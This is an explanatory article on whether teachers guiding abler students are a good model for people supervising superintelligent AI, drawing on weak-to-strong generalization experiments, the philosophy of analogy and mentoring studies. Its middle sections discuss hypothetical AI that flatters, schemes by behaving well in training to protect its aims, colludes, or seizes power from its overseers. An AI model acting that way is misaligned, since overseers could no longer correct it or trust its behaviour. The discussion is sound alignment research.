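# Whether teachers mentoring abler students are a valid model for humans supervising superintelligent AI

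## The claim that people can supervise superintelligent AI as teachers supervise abler students

The teaching analogy holds that people might keep control of artificial intelligence more capable than themselves, much as a teacher or mentor guides a student who becomes the more able of the two. The argument comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. It concerns superhuman models, which outperform people at the task in question, and above all superintelligent AI, which would outperform them at nearly all tasks. Good teachers do produce students better than themselves. There is dispute over whether that reveals much about supervising a superintelligent AI, partly because the usual evidence comes from AI models training other AI models rather than from teachers and pupils.

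### How people steer AI models now

Developers train a large AI model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months and acquires a broad base of information. The resulting base model can continue a piece of writing fluently but does not readily follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it for a shorter time on chosen material to steer how it uses that information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of further training on a large collection of radiological images.

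Human opinion enters mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning means rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones, and in RLHF the rewards derive from human judgment. The assistant model produces several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with the reward model, which can grade far more answers than people could read. Developers still use human preferences in building frontier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the jobs of the outside workers who help improve the company's models.

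All of this depends on people being right about which answer is better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, describes a case where they cannot tell, in which an assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human supervisors could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. In a December 2023 talk of the same title, Collin Burns contrasted this with a short program that doubles its input, which a person can judge by seeing that 2 goes in and 4 comes out. With the million-line program, the same person would be training the model on guesses, and it is unclear how a model trained that way would behave on work its supervisors never understood.

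Some training avoids this difficulty because a program can check the answer, as it can for many problems in mathematics and coding. Developers can then reward correct results without relying on human judgment. The difficulty remains for judgments that no program can make, such as whether a piece of software does what its user intended.

Part of the million-line example has since come true. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, described a software product at OpenAI that grew to about a million lines in five months, all of it written by the company's coding agent, Codex. A team of three engineers, later seven, directed the agent through written prompts. They could review its changes but did not have to, and checking became the bottleneck because their time and attention were limited. The concern in the 2023 paper, however, was code that people could not understand however long they looked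 at it. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still treated such code as a possibility if models kept improving.

### The argument from teaching

BlueDot Impact, which offers introductory courses on AI, presents the teaching analogy as the principle behind one line of research on this problem. It says humans might guide superhuman systems as teachers and professors mentor "students who ultimately become more capable than they are". The argument has roughly the following steps.

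1. Teachers and professors can usefully mentor students who become more capable than they are.
2. The mentoring works because a mentor can give useful direction without matching the student's ability, and the student's own ability does the rest.
3. People supervising a superintelligent AI would be in the same position as those mentors, in whatever respects make the mentoring work.
4. So people may be able to guide a superintelligent AI.

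BlueDot Impact states only the observation about mentors and the conclusion. The steps in between are a reconstruction, but the conclusion does not follow without something like them. The conclusion is also weak, since BlueDot Impact claims only that guidance may be possible, not that it will be reliable or that the present kind of human feedback will be enough.

Most of the many differences between an AI model and a student don't weaken the argument. A model's lack of a body, for example, matters only if having a body helps to explain why mentoring works. But a difference in how the learner takes in its supervisor's mistakes would matter, because the argument relies on the learner's ability making up for those mistakes.

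The AI case also needs something to play the part of the student's own ability, and for Burns and colleagues that something is pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, they reasoned, should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. Its supervisor then has no new skill to teach. The task is elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge it already has. Suppose a base model has processed a great many product reviews and can already distinguish praise from complaint. A batch of reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", some of them wrongly, might be enough to get the model to report the distinction, because the labels only have to indicate which of the things it already tracks the supervisor is asking about. (This makes the supervisor rather less of a teacher than the analogy suggests.)

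A forum post, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), illustrates the same process with a student learning from a textbook full of typos. The student considers only grammatical readings, and the typos are mostly ungrammatical, so the student learns more or less what a corrected edition would have taught. The comparison depends on the errors being random, as typos are. If the book gave the same wrong date for a battle in every chapter, in perfect grammar, the student would learn the wrong date. Mistakes like that, which follow a pattern a learner could pick up, are called systematic errors.

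### A small AI model in the supervisor's place

A direct test of the argument would need a superintelligent AI to supervise. Burns and his colleagues faced that obstacle in 2023. According to Burns's talk, earlier alignment work had mostly either theorized about future systems or run experiments on current models, which missed most of the problems that only future models would pose. The team instead used a second comparison, the small-model analogy, in which a small AI model stands in for the humans and a larger one for the superhuman model. The experimenters then observe what the larger model learns.

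OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, compares three arrangements. In ordinary machine learning, humans supervise AI systems weaker than themselves. In the future problem, humans supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the experiment, a small AI system supervises a large one, and researchers already have access to both. In one pairing, a model at about the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, supervised GPT-4.

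Burns told the audience that he had conflicting intuitions about what to expect. The large model trains on the small model's answers, so it might learn to copy them, mistakes included. But it also learned far more in pretraining, so it might answer correctly where the small model fails. In most of the experiments, the large model did better than the small model that trained it. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalization, though the large model usually fell well short of its full ability.

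After introducing the teachers and professors, BlueDot Impact asks whether the idea could really work and cites the OpenAI experiment as evidence, calling it "an analogy for superintelligent AI learning from humans". The experiment involved no human teachers or students, so it doesn't show whether people can mentor those abler than themselves, or why they succeed when they do, though a reader could easily think it confirmed the point about professors. It can separately support the conclusion that people may be able to guide a superintelligent AI. If small models resemble human supervisors closely enough, the success of small models is a reason to expect humans to succeed.

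Research on human teaching has the opposite strengths. It can show directly whether and how learners outdo their teachers, but it provides little evidence about AI unless a superintelligent AI resembles a human learner in the relevant ways. Good results from classrooms and from pairs of models would therefore be two arguments for the same conclusion, each with its own weak point, and neither could make up for a fault in the other.

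Later work still uses the small-model analogy. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a small language model acts as a human producing data and a large one acts as the superhuman model. In its April 2026 study, Anthropic wrote that the weak model "stands in for humans". It also called the weak model a "teacher", although in machine learning that term has normally meant the stronger model. In distillation, the usual procedure, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a more powerful and usually larger "teacher", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used the written reasoning of its large model DeepSeek-R1 to fine-tune smaller ones. The 2025 forum post accordingly calls the weak-to-strong method "reverse distillation".

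Burns and colleagues knew of earlier studies in which the student was at least as capable as its teacher, but in those studies the student also had access to the correct answers. A result about "teacher" and "student" models may therefore involve a strong teacher, a weak teacher alone, or a weak teacher whose student also has the correct answers. Only the weak teacher alone resembles a human supervising a superintelligent AI.

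### How the experiments keep score

A weak supervisor, in this literature, is the less capable party, human or model, whose labels or judgments train the more capable one. The more capable one is the strong student. Both receive a score against the ground truth, meaning the correct answers. Burns and colleagues ran each experiment in the same order:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on ground truth for some task. This model became the weak supervisor, and its score is the weak performance.
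2. They had the weak supervisor answer a fresh set of questions. Its answers, right and wrong together, became the weak labels, and they fine-tuned a large model on those labels to produce the strong student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on ground truth. The score of this copy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do at the task.

The student's score usually lies somewhere between the supervisor's score and the ceiling. The measure for how far up it lies is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

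PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (strong ceiling − supervisor's score)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60 percent of questions correctly, the strong student answers 75 percent, and the strong ceiling is 90 percent. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points over its supervisor, so the PGR is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. The PGR would be 0 if the student scored 60 percent and 1 if it scored 90 percent. It can also be negative when a student scores below its supervisor, although Anthropic describes 0 as the worst case. For example, a student at 54 percent would have a PGR of −0.2.

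PGR is a ratio, so a student that improves from 88 to 89 percent under a ceiling of 90 also has a PGR of 0.5, although its accuracy has barely changed. In the worked example, a student with a PGR of 0.5 still gets a quarter of the questions wrong, when the same model could have gotten only a tenth wrong.

PGR also measures how well a model does a task. The 2025 forum post raises, without fully settling, the question of whether a high score amounts to alignment or only to getting more capability out of a model. It argues that the method matters most where accurate feedback is scarce, and that human values are a clear case.

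A larger difficulty is that calculating a PGR requires the correct answers. The experimenters had them, but people supervising a superintelligent AI on questions they cannot judge would not, so they could not tell a student with a PGR of 0.9 from one with a PGR of 0.1. When an audience member at his talk pressed him on this, Burns agreed that the future problem would allow no such check, or at least no simple one. He suspected that researchers could still estimate how far to trust a model, for instance by seeing whether the supervisor's labels fit only one way of answering new questions or several conflicting ones. He described this as mostly future work.

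### What would make the analogy valid

"Valid" here has a narrow meaning taken from the same talk, in which Burns called an experimental setup analogous if its results today are qualitatively similar to those researchers would get with future superhuman models. The broad pattern has to carry over: whether students outperform their supervisors at all, whether they learn their supervisors' mistakes, whether a wider gap in ability helps or hurts, and which remedies work. Nobody expects a GPT-2-level model and a human supervisor to produce the same PGR.

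The same test applies to the teaching analogy, which is valid to the extent that what happens when people mentor abler students broadly matches what would happen when people supervise a superintelligent AI. The analogy may hold on some points but not others. For example, mentoring might be a fair guide to whether a learner can surpass its supervisor but a poor guide to whether it copies the supervisor's errors.

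No one can apply the test directly, because one side of the comparison lies in the future. Burns conceded that no one knows exactly what future models will look like. Researchers can instead look for differences that would change the pattern, and try cases that are a little closer to the real one. Burns and colleagues proposed one such experiment, in which third-grade schoolchildren, aged eight or nine, would supervise the strongest available models. If the results resembled those from small models, the small-model analogy would look sounder. The experiment would also put a human in the supervisor's place, as in the teaching analogy.

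Critics object most strongly that a superhuman model, having learned from so much human writing, may copy human errors more readily than large models copy small models' errors. Their other main objection is that the gap in ability between people and a superintelligent AI would be far wider than the gap between any teacher and student.

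## Where supervising an AI resembles teaching a person and where it differs

Both objections concern a difference between teaching a student and supervising an AI. Philosophers of science have tried to explain when such a difference weakens an argument from analogy.

### What makes an argument from analogy good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument by analogy. A source case resembles a target case in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. Here the source is a teacher with an abler student, the target is people supervising a superintelligent AI, and the further feature is that the weaker party manages to guide the stronger.

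Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy, as the philosopher Peter Achinstein showed with swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as" relates swans to one another in the same logical way that "is congruent with" relates line segments. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but this is no reason to think congruent line segments are too, because the logical resemblance has nothing to do with why swans flock.

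In 1966, Mary Hesse set three requirements for analogies in science. The two cases must share observable properties. In the case we reason from, those properties must be causally connected to the feature we want to infer in the other. And the second case must not be known to lack anything essential to the first. An analogy between heat and fluids came to fail this third requirement. Physicists had drawn heavily on the flow of fluids to develop a theory of heat, but Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

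Paul Bartha's 2010 account is more flexible. It requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature to be inferred. It also requires that no critical difference stop the same connection from holding in the target. Which differences are critical depends on the argument. For example, a square has the largest area of any rectangle with the same perimeter, which is a decent reason to guess that a cube has the largest volume of any box with the same surface area, even though rectangles and boxes differ in many ways that someone might call essential. To test the guess, Bartha would check whether each thing the proof about rectangles relies on could have a counterpart in three dimensions.

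Testing the teaching analogy means starting from why mentoring works and looking for counterparts in the AI case. Textbooks on reasoning treat an analogy as more plausible when its conclusion is weak, which favours BlueDot Impact's wording, "may be possible". They also treat it as less plausible when people know little about either case, and the two guidelines can conflict. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that the other planets resemble Earth in orbiting the sun and turning on an axis, so it was "not unreasonable" to think that they too have inhabitants. Susan Stebbing later found the argument suggestive because it concluded so little, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. Nobody has yet observed a superintelligent AI, so a reader who agrees with Mill will want evidence beyond the success of good teachers before accepting even BlueDot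 Impact's "may be possible".

### Skill, elicitation and aims

Why mentoring works depends on what the mentor is trying to do. A mathematics teacher may pass on a skill, such as completing the square. The teacher may instead elicit an ability the pupil already has. If a pupil senses gaps in proofs but never thinks to mention them, the teacher only has to ask. The teacher may also try to shape a pupil's aims, hoping the pupil will become a mathematician who admits to a gap in a proof even when a prize depends on it.

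The teaching analogy rests on the observation that students come to outdo their teachers in skill. We can infer little about their aims from it, because equally skilled people can have very different aims. A chess teacher can help a pupil become a champion, but could not predict from the pupil's rating whether the champion would later take bribes from gamblers to lose games.

Ajeya Cotra makes a similar point in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, with a story about an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are "saints", who want to help. Others are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run, or "schemers", who want the company for themselves. Any of them could do well on a test devised by an eight-year-old, so the child can't tell from a good result which kind of adult got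 the job.

Even a teacher who shapes a student's aims may not control them later, and in human teaching that is often how it should be. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, argues that people have always faced an alignment problem, because they raise children who share their values but can also change or reject them. She says teachers must strike the same balance between guidance and autonomy, and that the very best students challenge their mentors. A professor may be delighted when a former student overturns the professor's life's work. For people supervising a superintelligent AI, such independence could be the failure they were trying to prevent.

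Elicitation has more to do with a model's aims than skill does, and Burns and colleagues hoped it would help developers shape the aims of other models. They suggested that if weak supervisors could get a strong model to report reliably whether a piece of code is safe, developers could use that model to judge and train other superhuman models. What the first model had learned about people's intentions would then help guide the others' behavior. But the plan works only if the judging model reports what it has learned about the code, and a sycophantic model would report whatever its supervisors wanted to hear. Developers would also need some assurance about the judge's own aims.

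AI developers already work directly on their models' aims. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. The journalist Sigal Samuel asked Amanda Askell how sure she was that such a document shapes Claude's character and not merely the character Claude pretends to have. Askell replied that she wanted "more and better science around this". In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, Cotra similarly said she did not yet know what tests would convince her that a model had a deeply rooted motivation not to escape human control.

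### The comparison feature by feature

A difference can be harmless for one of these jobs and serious for another, so the last column of the table gives the job each difference affects most.

| Feature | Teacher and abler student | People and superintelligent AI | Job most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to learn | Usually present, and it helps to make up for poor teaching | Training changes the model whether or not it has anything like such a wish | Aims |
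| Shared psychology and values | Both are human | The model has learned about people, largely from their writing, without a human brain or childhood | Elicitation and aims |
| Gap in ability | Usually one subject, opening over years | Nearly all tasks, perhaps from the start of supervision | All three |
| Outside checks | Exams, peers, other teachers, experiments that fail | Programs can check some proofs and code, but not whether an answer is what people really wanted | Elicitation and aims |
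| Number of tries | Very many students, and one failure rarely harms the rest | Many with weaker models, perhaps few with one that could take control | Aims |
| Who holds power | Institutions that the student's skill does not threaten | People at first, possibly the AI later | Aims |
| Teacher's own mastery | Complete for a school syllabus, partial for research | None on the hardest tasks | Skill |

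A model's lack of a wish to learn may not matter for elicitation, because training adjusts the model directly. It would matter a great deal if the model behaved well in training only to keep its aims from being changed, as Cotra's schemer would. Only evidence from real systems can show how often anything like this happens.

A pupil who hears that an essay should be "fair to both sides" knows roughly what the teacher means. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may interpret the phrase correctly too, which makes elicitation easier. But the same familiarity with people could make people's mistakes easier to predict, and so to copy, a problem that Burns and colleagues call imitation saliency. A model could also understand human values without sharing them, as a confidence trickster does with a victim's.

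The gap in ability is hard to describe because abilities can be uneven. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, people who discuss AI progress often assume that all intelligent beings fall roughly on a single scale from less to more intelligent, which would put a gifted student one step above the teacher and a superintelligent AI far above both. But a student who overtakes a professor in physics may still know less than the professor about running a laboratory, or about which results tend to turn out to be wrong. Supervisors of an AI with uneven abilities might likewise still be the experts in some areas, but a superintelligent AI would, by definition, leave them very few.

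Teachers get credit for some corrections that come from other sources. A physics student with a muddled teacher can also find mistakes through textbooks, classmates and experiments. If that student becomes a better physicist than the teacher, the case is weaker evidence of what a teacher alone could do, and studies of real mentors have to separate the teacher's effect from that of the other sources. A superintelligent AI could also run experiments, which might correct its physics but would not correct a mistaken idea of what people want, because the only evidence on that comes from people.

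Developers get more tries than teachers, since they can retrain a model from the beginning and nobody can repeat a childhood. Cotra describes a disagreement about how much practice will help. Optimists expect many chances to experiment on nearer-term problems that resemble the real one, and expect the solutions to carry over fairly easily. Pessimists expect few chances to practise on the hardest parts, such as deliberate deception, and often believe that only a couple of years will separate the first models that truly scheme from models powerful enough to determine the long-run future.

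For aims, the difference in power probably weakens the comparison with teaching the most. A physicist who outgrows her professor gains no authority over him, and both remain subject to the same university and courts. A superintelligent AI could gain power over its supervisors, and its good behaviour under human control is poor evidence of what it would do once people could no longer stop it. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on the same blog as Cotra's essay, calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters before he abdicated, when he had seen only how they behaved while he ruled. A few teachers have had pupils who later gained power over them, and these cases are not all reassuring. Seneca tutored Nero, who became emperor and eventually ordered Seneca to kill himself.

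A teacher's mastery of the subject matters less than it may first seem. A professor supervising a doctoral thesis is a fairer comparison with someone supervising a superintelligent AI than a schoolteacher marking calculus exercises, because the schoolteacher has done the exercises, while the professor has solved only problems similar to the student's. A supervisor who only needs to draw out an ability the AI already has may not need mastery at all. The analogy of a small model supervising a larger one has a related weakness, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. Their large models had already learned from text showing human-level performance, so the ability was there to be elicited. A superintelligent AI may not have comparable examples of superhuman performance to learn from, so its superhuman abilities may be harder to elicit.

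### What a defender can still say

Despite these differences, a weaker party can sometimes guide a stronger one, as when a professor steers a brilliant student away from a dead end. That example refutes the claim that such guidance is never possible, but a careful critic will make a narrower claim that it doesn't refute, for example that guidance fails when the gap is very wide, when the stronger party holds the power, or when nobody can check the answers. The critic must then say which condition makes guidance fail, and experimenters can vary some of those conditions.

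A better defence of the analogy is that elicitation requires less of a teacher than instruction does. Teaching a piece of music requires being able to play it, or at least read it, but someone who wants to hear a song that a pianist already knows can hum a few bars badly and the pianist will fix the wrong notes. If people only need to elicit what a superintelligent AI already knows how to do, their own lack of mastery is no longer a critical difference. Part of the gap in ability may even help, because a better pianist can recognise a song from worse humming.

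A weak supervisor may be able to elicit an ability the AI already has, much as someone humming a tune badly can prompt a pianist who knows it to play it correctly. This fails if the supervisor's errors are systematic, because the AI can then learn the errors as if they were the intended task. It also fails if the AI is pursuing a different goal. The more a defender of the teaching analogy relies on elicitation, the less ordinary teaching counts as evidence, and the more the case depends on experiments with models that already have the ability in question.

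### Rival analogies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a respectable analogy can lose its force when a clearly better one supports the opposite conclusion. Several writers have proposed alternatives to the teacher and student analogy, some of them much gloomier, and these deserve equally strict scrutiny. A forum post, *Against most AI risk analogies*, argues that people who worry about AI readily criticise comparisons with toasters or Google Maps and should be as rigorous about the comparisons they favour.

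In Cotra's analogy, an eight-year-old has to hire an adult to run a company. The child could ask each candidate to explain a strategy, but cannot tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good. Choosing the adult whose decisions most resemble the child's own would give the company an eight-year-old's judgment. The child could also give several adults a trial period and keep whoever produced the best results, but sycophants and schemers would do well in a trial too. Cotra argues that developers also select models mainly by their outward behaviour, because the models' inner workings are largely inscrutable.

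One assumption in the story is that the candidates arrive with their aims already formed, whereas a teacher gets a pupil early and helps to form the person. AI training resembles both situations, since it changes the model repeatedly but favours whatever scores well, regardless of why. Cotra says the analogy is not perfect, and reports that some optimists find the saints, sycophants and schemers too anthropomorphic, because advanced models may have no long-term goals.

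In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a much wider gap in ability than the one between teacher and student. He rules out disobedience by assuming that humans do what ants want, in terms of the ants' own concepts, and it still goes badly. In one scenario, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters for the ants but never study disease, so they can do nothing when the colonies begin to die. In another, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies. In another, the humans are allowed only to give information, and they cannot explain infection to an ant.

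If people stood in that relation to a superintelligent AI, they could not guide even a perfectly obedient student. The reply from elicitation doesn't help, because a person has to have a song in mind before humming it. But this depends on how wide the gap is, as Conitzer acknowledges. He considers milder possibilities, such as an AI that is vastly superior in only some respects, or one whose reasoning people could still follow with a lot of effort and help. He finds it fairly plausible that language, culture and help from AI could extend human understanding much further. But he sees no reason to be confident that people could come to understand everything important, and points out that after a century they still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics.

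Comparing supervision to parenting can support or undermine the idea that supervising an AI resembles teaching a person. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind, which people would then educate. He hoped that the child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If children respond to kindness and discipline because of extensive inherited machinery, the same upbringing might not have the same effect on an AI that lacks it. Parents also control a child's early surroundings. Partly for that reason, *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a critique of a book by De Kai, denies that ordinary users are the parents of AI. Developers have a better claim to that role because they choose what a model learns from.

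Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, thinks a mother under her baby's control is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and he wants developers to give AI something like a mother's care for people (Fortune, 2025). The example is real, and the gap in intelligence is far wider than in any classroom. But the mother's concern came mostly from evolution, not from the baby, and evolution does not produce it reliably. The forum post *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI?* points to the countless parents who neglect or abuse their children. The example therefore shows that a weak party can steer a strong one that already cares about it, but developers would still have to make AI care. Another forum post, *Should we align AI with maternal instinct?*, accepts that this goal may not be a terrible one but argues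 that developers are very far from being able to hit it with precision. TechCentral.ie also quotes Hinton as saying "You can't fire your mother", so his model would give up the power of dismissal that teachers and employers keep.

Choosing between these analogies partly requires learning more about AI. If people, given time and help, can understand the options that a much more capable system presents to them, the comparison with ants is wrong. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests that Cotra's child would be in a far better position if the child could read minds, and methods for reading an AI's aims from its internal workings would be the equivalent. Getting the candidates to criticise one another might also help, provided they did not collude. The teaching analogy would be stronger if models that developers reward for honesty on questions people can check were also honest on questions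 people cannot check, as Cotra's optimists expect. The crucial evidence for the parent-and-child analogy would be that an AI still cares about people once it has power over them, but nobody can safely collect that evidence in advance.

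## Studies of human learners who outdo their teachers

Few people dispute that some students surpass their teachers, but a study has to show more than that to support the teaching analogy. It should measure teacher and student on the same task, to confirm that the student became the abler of the two. It should also give some idea of how the student would have done with a different teacher or none, because a brilliant student can overtake a teacher who contributed nothing.

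Researchers on mentoring have mostly not asked whether protégés outdo their mentors. *Looking at Myself in the Future*, a study of science students from under-represented groups, defines a mentor as the more experienced person in the relationship and the protégé as the less experienced. A less experienced protégé can still be abler, but researchers who start from that definition have little reason to record whether the protégé surpassed the mentor.

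### Mentors and protégés in science

Mathematicians keep unusually good records of who trained whom. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) used the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database that then covered 114,666 mathematicians, and focused on 7,259 who graduated between 1900 and 1960. It measured success by how many protégés each mathematician went on to train. This is an odd measure of mathematical ability, but mathematicians who trained more people also tended to publish more, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences had trained far more than non-members.

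To see whether mentors made a difference, they built random versions of the family tree. Each version kept everyone's graduation date and number of protégés but shuffled who had trained whom. The real tree differed from the shuffled ones in three ways:

- Mentors who trained fewer than three people had protégés who went on to train 37 percent more people than expected.
- Mentors who trained ten or more had protégés who trained 29 percent more than expected, if those protégés graduated in the first third of the mentor's career.
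- Protégés from the last third of the same prolific mentors' careers trained 31 percent fewer than expected.

The least prolific mentors had protégés who went on to train more people than expected by chance. This is weaker support for the analogy than it may seem, because Malmgren and colleagues did not report how often a protégé outdid his or her own mentor, and a protégé of someone who trained two people needed to train only three to do so. They also could not tell why the pattern arose. Mentors with few protégés may give each one more attention, or students with a gift for mentoring may choose such mentors or be chosen by them.

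Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) studied careers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. *Mentorship, memory, and honor* reports that their models explained 34 to 44 percent of the variation in protégés' success. Having a mentor who would later win a prize was associated with a two- to fourfold increase in a protégé's chances of winning prizes, entering the National Academy of Sciences or becoming a scientific superstar. The prizes came later, so they cannot have attracted the students, although a reputation for promising work could have. A protégé who wins a prize has matched a prize-winning mentor but not necessarily surpassed them. These mentors were also among the ablest people in their fields, so they are poor stand-ins for a supervisor whose task exceeds their abilities.

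Students may surpass a mentor by learning from more than one. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, analysed the careers of over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry, again measuring success by how many doctoral students each later supervised. Those who had had several supervisors did better than those with one. Students whose supervisors had more varied expertise were more likely to supervise many students of their own, but also more likely to supervise none. *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* describes a 2018 study of nearly 19,000 researchers that similarly linked success to combining the knowledge of a doctoral mentor and a later postdoctoral mentor. A scientist who does this can go beyond both mentors even if neither understood the combination,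 but this depends on each mentor knowing something the student doesn't.

The average benefit of having a mentor is small. A meta-analysis of 166 studies, cited in *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence*, found a correlation of 0.19 between being mentored and academic success, which corresponds to about 4 percent of the variation in success between students.

### Whether better performers make better teachers

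A human supervising a superintelligent AI would be much less able than the AI, so it matters how much a teacher's own ability contributes to pupils' learning. In schools it seems to contribute a good deal. In *The Value of Smarter Teachers*, Hanushek, Piopiunik and Wiederhold (2019) compared teachers' cognitive skills with pupils' results in 31 countries and found the two strongly related. A country with good schools might have both skilled teachers and successful pupils without the teachers being the cause, so they also compared subjects within each country. Where teachers were better at mathematics than at reading, by international standards, their pupils tended to be too. However, the study used average teacher skills for each country, so it did not match pupils with their own teachers and could not show which pupils had overtaken them.

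Professional sport is closer to the AI case, because the coach can no longer compete with the players. In *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011) studied 68 head coaches in the National Basketball Association (NBA) over seven seasons, using 219 observations that each covered one coach in one season.

| Coach's own career | Coaches | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| NBA all-star | 16 | 53.3% |
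| NBA player, never an all-star | 26 | 48.8% |
| Never played in the NBA | 26 | 44.5% |

The advantage remained after Goodall and colleagues controlled for each team's spending on players. Depending on the other controls, teams coached by a former all-star won between 5.9 and 11.4 percentage points more of their games. Teams about to hire a former player had records much like those of teams about to hire someone who had never played in the league, which is evidence against the possibility that better teams simply hired more famous coaches. Over the three or four years after the hire, the former players' teams went from winning about 43 percent of their games to about 51 percent, while the other teams stayed at around 41 percent. The researchers did not model who decides to become a coach, and the former stars who do may be those with a particular gift for it.

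The coaches who had never played in the NBA won more than two games in five, so some people get respectable results while directing athletes whose level they never reached. Their win rate doesn't measure how much they helped, because every team had a coach and every game has a winner. Goodall and colleagues also checked whether the importance of a coach's playing career depended on how expensive the squad was, and found no clear pattern.

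In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) had adults play a game after receiving advice from people who had played it before. Across the studies, which had 8,693 participants, advice from the best players improved performance no more than advice from the rest. Recipients believed that the best players' advice had helped more, although nobody had told them how well their advisers had played. The best players gave more advice, and recipients apparently mistook the quantity of advice for quality. "Skillful performance and skillful teaching are not always the same thing," Levari told Carrier Management (2022). However, recipients had little time to put long advice into practice, and The Psychologist points out that they might have gained more from it later. Levari and his colleagues do not claim that an adviser's own performance is never a useful guide.

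The findings probably conflict partly because some teachers had much more to do than others. A person giving tips on a simple game needs only a fraction of what a good player knows, and the best players may not know which part a beginner lacks. A schoolteacher has to explain a whole subject and answer unexpected questions about it. A coach works with the same team for months and also decides who plays. The abler teachers did better in the longer jobs, and supervising a superintelligent AI would be a long and varied job, more like coaching than giving tips.

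A defender of the analogy could object that schoolteachers pass on a skill, whereas people supervising an AI may only need to elicit one. But NBA players already have the skill when they reach the league, and teams still tended to win more when their coach had more expertise. Goodall and colleagues suggest that a former star may earn the players' trust by showing good judgment. If trust explains the advantage, the finding has little bearing on AI, because AI training works without trust.

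Students could surpass their teachers even if teacher ability had a large effect on learning. Suppose pupils score 80 after a year with a strong teacher and 70 after a year with a weak one, and the weak teacher would score 60 on the same test. The weak teacher's pupils lose 10 points by not having the strong teacher, but they still outscore their own teacher by 10. Both Hanushek and colleagues and Goodall and colleagues estimated this kind of loss. Finding out whether students outdo their teachers requires giving the teachers the same test.

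### A child who signed better than his parents

In *When learners surpass their models*, Singleton and Newport (2004) studied a deaf boy they called Simon, whose deaf parents had both learned American Sign Language (ASL) after the age of 15. His parents were his only source of ASL, and like most people who learn a language late, they made many grammatical mistakes. When Simon was seven, Singleton and Newport tested him, his parents, and eight children whose parents were native signers on ASL morphology, the system by which parts of a sign combine to change its meaning.

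Simon did substantially better than his parents, and on most of the parts of signs tested, he did as well as the children of native signers. The exception was a complex set of forms called classifiers, which even those children master late. *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2005) notes that Simon used classifiers more consistently than his parents did but did not make them fully regular.

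This is much better evidence for the analogy than a famous professor with a more famous student, because teacher and learner took the same test and Simon's parents clearly contributed, since without them he would have had no ASL to improve on. The study covers only one child, but Ross and Newport later found a similar outcome in three other deaf children, whose hearing parents had learned ASL late. One of them, Sarah, learned it entirely from her mother, who produced the required forms for motion only about 15 percent of the time. Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input* that Sarah produced these forms with 76 percent consistency by the age of ten.

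Sarah's case is surprising because her mother was usually wrong. The variety of her mother's mistakes seems to have helped, because no single mistake stood out as the pattern to learn.

Simon's parents most often signed vehicles with a handshape that is not typical in ASL. Simon used that wrong handshape consistently, as Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) recount in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*. Singleton and Newport took this as evidence that he was not learning from a better signer. It also means he did not know which of his parents' habits were correct. He consistently used the forms they used most often, and his ASL was good because those forms were usually right.

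A child who always uses a parent's most common form will eliminate the parent's errors if they are scattered, but will make them more frequent if one error dominates. If the parent uses the correct form 60 percent of the time and several wrong forms the other 40 percent, this child will always be right, while a child who copies the parent's proportions will be right 60 percent of the time. If the parent instead uses a single wrong form 60 percent of the time and the correct one 40 percent, the first child will never be right, while the second will be right 40 percent of the time.

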